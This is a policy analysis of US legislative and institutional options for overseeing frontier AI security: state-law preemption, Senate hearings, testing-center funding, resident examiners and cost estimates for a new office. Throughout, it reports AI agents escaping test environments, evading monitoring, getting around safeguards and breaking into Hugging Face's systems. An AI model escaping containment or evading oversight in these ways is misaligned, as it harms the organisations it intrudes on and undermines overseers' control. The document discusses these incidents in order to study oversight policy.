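Two attempts to override state AI laws without a strong replacement have failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the 2026 defense authorization act also failed, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*.

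The dispute also delays proposals that hardly anyone opposes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Republicans who want preemption need some Democrats. Those Democrats can ask for strict federal rules in return, but the White House and parts of the industry dislike such rules, and agreeing to them loses some Republican votes.

The testing center became part of this bargain when Obernolte and Trahan put it in the same draft as preemption. The center is popular, so it makes the combined bill easier to support, and passing it separately would remove that advantage. No sponsor has publicly given this as a reason for delay, and the House may have been short of time in an election year. But the center's own bill doesn't require Congress to settle the argument over state laws first.

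The administration can also challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If such lawsuits succeed, the White House will have less reason to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption.

### The Senate bill and the defense bill

A few senators can also stall a bipartisan bill. The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorize the testing center, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. An earlier version passed that committee in 2024, and its sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, resisted, and that the defense bill left it out. Cruz has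 since become chairman of the Commerce Committee, which received the new version in February.

The defense bill attracts sponsors because Congress passes one nearly every year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A newer text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December.

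Section 234 of that text would start a pilot program on automated tools for securing the data in AI systems. Such tools typically look for sensitive data that unauthorized people can access. The program would help protect the military's AI from theft and tampering, but it would do little about attackers who use AI or about AI agents that escape from a company's laboratory.

Two other sections of the defense bill would write the Pentagon's existing Science, Technology, and Innovation Board and research security program into law. Congress could do the same for the Commerce Department's center, which already takes part in national security testing.

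### The September hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his accord with six AI companies, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, disagrees with most other Republicans on AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he was preparing a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

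Hawley compared AI to other dangerous products, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the Senate hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

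Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that courts could apply state injury law and the federal ban on unfair business practices. Criminal law is less suitable, because prosecutors often have to prove intent. Ohm recommended strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful.

Liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent break-ins without requiring a new agency. But a victim, such as a hospital, can sue only after it has been harmed and has noticed the intrusion.

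Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also want testing. Their bill would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These could include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, or serious harm to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. That is a very wide remit for a department whose laboratories have far more expertise in weapons than in labor markets, and it could put off senators who mainly want protection against attacks.

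The other Republicans were more worried about losing to China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition, while Ashley Moody asked about transparency, information sharing and incident reports. Federal testing would be useful even to a senator who cared only about foreign AI. Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped from a testing environment.

Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said there was a "growing understanding" that voluntary commitments were not enough. The Congressional Research Service cites one existing proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

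Much of the expert evidence came from private organizations. One example is *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), written testimony from the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns of risky behavior by agents across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. Painter told senators it was critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems doing. A federal office could supply that information regularly, but in September the subcommittee was getting much of it from METR, and only because it had invited Painter to testify.

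Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another evaluator, wanted the law to require evaluators to work inside companies while the companies develop and use models. He also wanted developers to keep records of agents' written reasoning, so investigators could trace what an agent did and why. Such records would have helped anyone investigating the summer's break-ins.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, warned that checking AI may get harder (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. If companies automate their research, he expects groups of agents hundreds of times larger, with people relying on explanations that AI systems write for them. A government office that read only a company's summaries would have the same problem, which is a good reason to give its staff direct access to models and logs.

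### What Cantwell and Rounds asked for

On 13 October, two days before the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to its chair, Jay Clayton, and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Cantwell, of Washington, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds, of South Dakota, is the Republican chairman of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* sets out what they want from each part of the government.

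| Body | What the senators want |
| --- | --- |
| NIST and its testing center | Faster work on standards and on frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI |
| The administration | Enough money and technical expertise for the center to keep pace with new models |
| The center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories | The capacity to test models independently for serious national security risks |
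| Qualified private testers | Tests that complement the government's own |

The senators also called for auditing and defensive AI. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, got around safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. This figure apparently covers everything from small oddities to serious failures, so it isn't a count of companies that agents had broken into.

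Cantwell took the same position at a separate hearing on AI and telecommunications, where she argued that the government should be in charge of testing frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and from experts in cybersecurity, biological defense and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The October letter matters more because a Republican with a role in defense policy signed it. But the senators were asking for existing bodies to be strengthened, which would take money that a letter can't provide.

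Other letters had support from only one party. In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, pressed the administration about its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Members of both parties seem more comfortable asking for better testers than criticizing the president's record.

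### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. The majority party's senior member on a committee usually becomes its chair, so Cantwell is likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. She is a sponsor of the bill to authorize the testing center, and as chair she would decide whether the committee votes on it.

The change may be less helpful to a large package like the June draft. ArentFox Schiff counted leading House Democrats among the draft's opponents, and they will soon have more power to block preemption. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill for the center alone seems more likely to pass, since Republicans voted for one in June and the administration has requested more money for the center.

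Congress can change its oversight sooner than it can change the law. Committee majorities can demand documents and compel witnesses to appear, which the Democrats who wrote to the administration in August could not do. A majority could seek the unpublished framework for reviewing new models, or ask what testers found before the June shutdown. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Congress could bring tougher oversight and a federal standard, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

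### Public concern and support for a new office

Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the election campaigns, so the Democrats can't easily claim that voters told them to create an AI security office. But the result doesn't suggest that voters would object to one either.

People who want AI to be safe may not want a new federal body. They might prefer state laws, lawsuits against careless companies, or a halt to the most advanced research. If a poll asks whether the government should make AI safe, people with all these views will probably say yes. A better question would name the office, its powers and its cost, and offer the alternatives.

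Organized groups also agree more on the general aim than on a particular law. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the White House to release information about its review framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. They wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share how the reviews work. Their request would cost almost nothing and create no agency. When Obernolte and Trahan proposed a detailed bill in June, groups with very different interests each opposed something in it.

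### What the companies ask for

The technology industry broadly supports a federal center that tests models and writes standards. In a statement collected in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Sen. Young's office, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said that Congress "must empower" NIST and the center, and that NIST was short of resources. OpenAI has called for more money for the center.

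Companies have practical reasons to support the center. Government testers can find problems before customers do, and a respected American standard can help sell American products abroad. The center also cannot stop a release, so supporting it carries little risk for a developer.

There is less agreement about rules that bind companies. The Washington Examiner reported industry resistance to the auditing requirements in the June draft. Developers differ in how strict a rule they will accept, judging by the draft bills that lobbyists for the largest ones have offered lawmakers. Strict rules can also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new rivals. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by limiting its outside assessments to the developers with the highest revenue and spending.

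At the time of the September hearing, OpenAI supported legislation in general but didn't commit itself to a particular bill. Hawley invited its chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. It also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and wanted a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". In its statement, OpenAI didn't say whether it would accept Hawley's liability rules, mandatory tests by the Energy Department, or an emergency order to take one of its models offline.

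## Choosing the form of a dedicated office

Members of Congress who want the government to test AI models still have to decide who should do it and with what powers. Five forms of office are realistic. Congress could put the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, into law and enlarge it, or create a new agency to review frontier models. The White House could get a permanent AI security coordinator. The intelligence agencies could expand a center they already run, or the government and industry could jointly run an information-sharing body.

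The costs and times in the table are rough estimates. Those for a new agency assume about 200 staff.

| | CAISSI in law, enlarged | New review agency | White House coordinator | Intelligence center | Sharing body with industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Statute for an existing center | New statute | Order, or a statute to make it last | Existing powers and NSPM-11 | Agreement or grant, with legal protection from Congress |
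| Powers | Testing and advice, unless Congress adds more | Could compel reviews and restrict models | Brings agencies together; can't compel companies | Labels models; shares intelligence | None over its members |
| Access to secrets | Some | Would have to build it | Very good | Best | Poor; relies on declassified warnings |
| Independence | Low while the commerce secretary controls it | Potentially high | Very low | Good from companies, low from the president | Depends on who pays |
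| Cost a year | $25–100 million | $100 million or more | $10–20 million | $25–100 million, mostly secret | $10–30 million |
| Time to set up | Months after a law passes | Two years or more after a law passes | Weeks by order | Months | Six months to a year |
| Most likely failure | Its department starves or redirects it | It starts late, or the industry captures it | The president loses interest | Its findings don't reach people outside | Companies keep quiet |

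### A larger testing center

Enlarging CAISI is the easiest way to get more testing soon, because the center already has skilled staff and companies already give it their models. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give the center $50–100 million a year. By the think tank's count, the center had received only $30 million in total since 2024, while Britain had committed over $330 million to its own institute. The think tank also wants the center to send security officials and congressional committees a quarterly report on AI competition, with a classified annex. They would then hear from the center regularly, whether or not the commerce secretary took an interest in its work.

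More money wouldn't give the center power over companies, as Britain's experience shows. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. The gaps include no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would add such powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

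| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who checks the models | How strict it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards; tests before a company uses a model even internally |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | A license before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

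The SAFE AI Act would also let the testing center limit how quickly a company's models improve and require people to oversee automated AI research. The center could therefore act while a danger is still developing, which is hard to do by testing a finished model.

Private checkers would let the government hire fewer specialists. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarized it, would have made a Commerce Department under secretary responsible for licensing them. Companies that broke the law would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But each of the largest developers would have hired its own checker. There are only a handful of these developers, so a checker that angered one could lose a large part of its income.

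Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), suggests a safer order in which government examiners would do the checking first. Accredited private organizations would assist them only once the market for their services was strong enough to resist capture, meaning control by the companies they are supposed to check.

### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser's proposal grew out of the June shutdown of two Anthropic models. Rasser wants a statutory agency to review the security risks of frontier models, with new legal authority for emergency remedies, safeguards against capture and enough money to do the work. He also wants a path for allies to recognize each other's tests, so that a developer whose model was tested in Britain might not have to repeat the test in the United States. The same process would apply to every developer whose models raise comparable questions.

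Rasser's most useful idea is that remedies should be proportionate. In June, such an agency might have ordered Anthropic to limit Fable to verified customers for three days while government testers tried to reproduce Amazon's finding. The agency could then have tightened the order if they succeeded, or let it expire if they failed.

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, earlier proposed moving the testing center out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent regulator. The department also promotes American business, which gives a commerce secretary a reason to keep a popular model on sale. Independence would remove that conflict. But the new agency would need its own lawyers, security officers and personnel staff before it could begin reviews, and it would lose easy access to the rest of NIST.

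Congress could also create an emergency power without a new agency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would provide a clearer legal basis than export controls, but the department would still need somebody to check the facts before giving the order, which was the main thing missing in June.

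### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would regulate AI much like nuclear materials and dangerous germs. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

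This scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Biosafety levels range from work with harmless microbes on an open bench to work with viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or cabinets. An AI scale might require ordinary security for a model that can only find well-known software flaws, while a model that could break into a hospital's computers by itself might have to stay on isolated machines with a full record of who used it.

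An agreed scale would have helped officials judge Amazon's finding in June. It would be harder to write than the biosafety levels, because an AI model can become more dangerous when somebody writes better software, while a virus in a freezer doesn't. Six months is also optimistic, since NIST's guidance on measuring how much a model helps a novice is still a draft and covers only one part of what the scale would need.

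The framework would also place a team of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. Their work would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions, which should reassure people who fear the government would use safety as an excuse to control what chatbots say.

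An examiner at OpenAI in July could have read the logs of the agent's escape without waiting for the company to report it. But the framework doesn't say which department would employ the examiners or whether they could stop a release. Those two choices would largely determine whether companies took the examiners seriously.

The third part of the framework covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to test their systems independently before deployment and tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil penalties. This part would do little about a developer that never sold to the military.

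### A coordinator, a secret center or a sharing body

A White House coordinator's office is the quickest kind to create, and with the president's support it can get results without a new law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies will probably take that deadline seriously as long as Trump does.

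Making the job permanent is harder. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021, but the Senate didn't confirm its first director until June, and the office didn't get substantial funding until November, when it received $21 million. A president can also ignore a White House office that the law requires. Congress created a White House pandemic office by law in December 2022, but news reports in 2025 described it as almost empty after Trump returned to office.

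A center inside the intelligence agencies would avoid some of these delays, since the NSA already has one. It could compare a model's test results with secret intelligence about what foreign hackers are planning, which no civilian office could easily do. But outsiders can't tell whether the center's tests are any good. The outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would help them judge. The federation argues that the extra cost would be manageable because the assessors would come from research centers that already work under Defense Department contracts.

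Outside assessors would improve the tests, but an information-sharing body run with industry would be better at getting warnings to hospitals and utilities. It would also be cheap, because its members would supply much of the information.

Members might report only what was convenient. A company might share the address of a foreign hacker's server but stay silent about an escape by its own AI agent. Legal protection would help with honest companies, but for the others the government would need to require reporting or use examiners with access to the logs.

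### What earlier offices can teach

CISA is the best precedent for enlarging an existing body. It began as the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a part of the Department of Homeland Security that already had staff, a budget and relationships with infrastructure companies. The House passed a bill to turn the directorate into an agency in December 2017, the Senate followed in October 2018, and Trump signed the law on 16 November 2018. Few opposed the change, partly because it cost little and gave the new agency no sweeping power over business.

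Congress later gave CISA more powers. At the start of 2021, it let the agency use subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems connected to the internet, and the 2022 law on incident reports went further. An agency that starts weak can therefore be strengthened later. But CISA didn't get its subpoena power until more than two years after it was created, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

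CISA's statute also did little to protect its director. Trump fired the first one, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs defended the security of that year's election. A bill for the testing center could give its director a fixed term and require the president to tell Congress the reason for any removal. The president could still fire the director, but it would be more awkward to end another director's tenure after four days.

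The executive branch can dismiss the members of a board that has no statute, as it did with the Cyber Safety Review Board. Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021 so that officials and private experts could investigate major cyber incidents and publish what went wrong. The most important of its three completed reviews, published in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

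That investigation ended without a report. Even before the department disbanded the board, it relied on companies to cooperate because it could not compel evidence. A similar board for AI could have given an official account of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would need a law to protect unfinished investigations, and subpoena power to get records that companies withheld.

Bank examiners are the closest precedent for putting officials inside AI companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones, where they can read internal records and question staff throughout the year. Fees from banks pay for the office, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year, but its budget depends on the industry it supervises.

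These examiners don't always notice a danger. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by a team in its London office, although the comptroller had around 65 examiners at the bank. Others notice the danger but don't act firmly enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open warnings about problems there, roughly three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

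An examiner at an AI company would need a clear way to get a decision on a warning. For example, a law could require the company to answer a serious finding within two days, and refer any unresolved dispute to a named official who could pause the work. Federal law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI would reduce the risk of regulatory capture, but would also make it harder to hire people who expected to return to the industry.

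### What an office of 40 specialists would cost

The following budget is an assumption, because nobody has published a detailed plan for such an office. It uses 40 specialists, about the number needed when several model reviews overlap. Each earns $250,000, roughly the most that federal pay rules normally allow, and overhead adds 40 percent:

40 × $250,000 × 1.4 = $14 million a year

Staffing a dedicated office would by itself cost more than CAISI's entire allocation of about $10 million. The office would also need computing power and secure rooms for classified discussions.

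| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 40, as above | $14.0 million |
| Ordinary computing | 256 rented AI processors, running all year at $3 an hour each | $6.7 million |
| Classified computing | 128 processors at $50,000 each, including servers, replaced every four years; running costs equal to the yearly purchase cost | $3.2 million |
| Secure offices | 10,000 square feet at $1,000 a square foot, spread over ten years; $1 million a year to run | $2.0 million |
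| Total | | $25.9 million |

This is close to the $28 million the administration requested for the center in 2027 and above the $20 million a year in the bill the House Science Committee approved. But the office would have to pay for its processors and secure rooms at the start, so its first year would cost about $40 million, even if later years averaged much less.

A dedicated office could have trouble getting classified computing even if it had the money. In 2025, the military's Central Command bought 28 advanced Nvidia processors for its classified work. Its chief data officer said nobody else in the Defense Department seemed to have that much capacity on classified networks, according to the America First Policy Institute. An office that needed 128 processors could not assume another agency had any to spare.

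Ordinary computing is the least certain cost. Testing whether an agent can work for days without supervision takes far more computing than asking a chatbot 600 chemistry questions. If the office needed four times as much ordinary computing, its yearly cost would rise to about $46 million.

Placing eight resident examiners at each of six developers would add 48 people, or $16.8 million a year at the same cost per person. With the original computing budget, the total would then be about $43 million. That is a large increase for CAISI but less than a fiftieth of the administration's 2027 request for CISA.

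### The case against a new office

About a dozen federal bodies already share responsibility for AI security, and another could add to the confusion. Companies would have one more office to brief, and agencies would compete for the same few specialists. These are good reasons not to create an agency that repeats the NSA's tests, but much weaker reasons not to enlarge CAISSI, which already exists. A new law could also transfer duties instead of duplicating them, and specify which office leads when agencies disagree.

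Another objection is that industry would capture the office. Many of the best testers have worked for AI companies and may hope to do so again. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem in its critique of a proposed federal framework, under which the testing center would have worked with AI companies to develop ways to measure dangerous abilities in their own models. The center can't ignore the companies, because they know their models best, but they would have an interest in tests that their products could pass.

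Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, since another company's complaint set off the June shutdown. He is right that leaving the system alone doesn't keep industry out, but this doesn't show that a new agency would do better, because lobbyists could target a permanent office continually. Whether it did better would depend on details such as waiting periods for departing staff, published reasons for decisions, and testers who can reproduce a company's results independently.

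Delay is a more serious problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those parts would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. By comparison, five months passed between the announcement of Mythos and Anthropic's September report on its models' break-ins.

The draft partly addresses this by giving the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Congress could also put CAISSI into law first and let it hire while officials wrote the remaining rules. Neither step would remove the delay entirely, because some of it comes from a lack of agreed evaluation methods, which a legal deadline wouldn't produce. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are still none for loss of control, or even for a model's ability to help with biological and chemical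 weapons.

It also warned Congress not to override state laws before the federal system worked, because the public could lose state protections long before it got federal ones. The three December proposals avoid this danger because none would override stronger state laws.

The hardest objection to answer is that an office could create a false sense of safety. If a model passes a federal review, a hospital may assume it is safe to use, even though the reviewers looked only at hacking. Legislators may also feel they have dealt with the problem. The bank failures show that a false sense of safety can arise even where examiners have real powers and decades of experience.

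The office could reduce the danger by publishing what it had and had not tested, and by letting outsiders check whether it could find skills hidden in models. It would still make mistakes, but the government already reviews models in secret, and companies already release them with official approval. A better-staffed office that admitted its limits would probably mislead people less than the current arrangement does.

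### How to choose

Choosing the form of a dedicated office should start with identifying which function is failing. Otherwise, the government could easily pick the most impressive office and then find that it doesn't do the job.

| Weakest function | Typical sign | Form most likely to repair it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Officials hear of an incident from the victim or the press | Resident examiners, or a legal duty on developers to report |
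| Evaluate | A decision rests on a company's own claim | An enlarged CAISSI, with an intelligence center for secret tests |
| Warn | Banks hear on the first day and rural hospitals hear much later | A sharing body with industry, working with CISA |
| Decide | Agencies disagree about who is in charge, or no law fits | A coordinator for the first problem; a review agency with emergency powers for the second |
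| Respond | Nobody can remove an intruder or install a patch in time | None of the five; CISA and infrastructure operators need the staff and money |

The last row matters because a new AI office could take money that would do more good elsewhere. For example, even a perfect test of a model won't help a water utility with one computer technician install patches faster.

The next step is to check whether the form that fits has enough votes in Congress. A White House coordinator doesn't need a vote, and an intelligence center can grow within existing law if the NSA has the money. Putting CAISSI into law has the best record in Congress, where a committee approved it 29–0 in June. It also fits the AI framework that Senator Cantwell released in October, which includes a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

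Resident examiners and a power to block models have less support so far. Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group are Republicans. Their interest is encouraging, but the group favors "targeted" solutions, and joining does not commit members to a particular bill.

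State AI laws could be part of a deal. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would override these laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework would be beneficial only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

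For the agent break-ins, this procedure starts with detection. Resident examiners would improve detection most directly, but there aren't yet enough votes in Congress for them. A reasonable second choice would be a law requiring developers to report such incidents, with CAISSI receiving the technical details and passing them to CISA. This would need fewer new staff and could go into the bill that makes the center permanent. The law should also require developers to search their own test records.

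If Congress would not accept even that, the testing center's bill would still be worth passing. It should let the center hire quickly, protect its right to publish, and provide close to the $28 million the administration has already requested. Sponsors could add the reporting duty by amendment after the next serious incident, when more members would vote for it and the center would already have staff able to read the reports.
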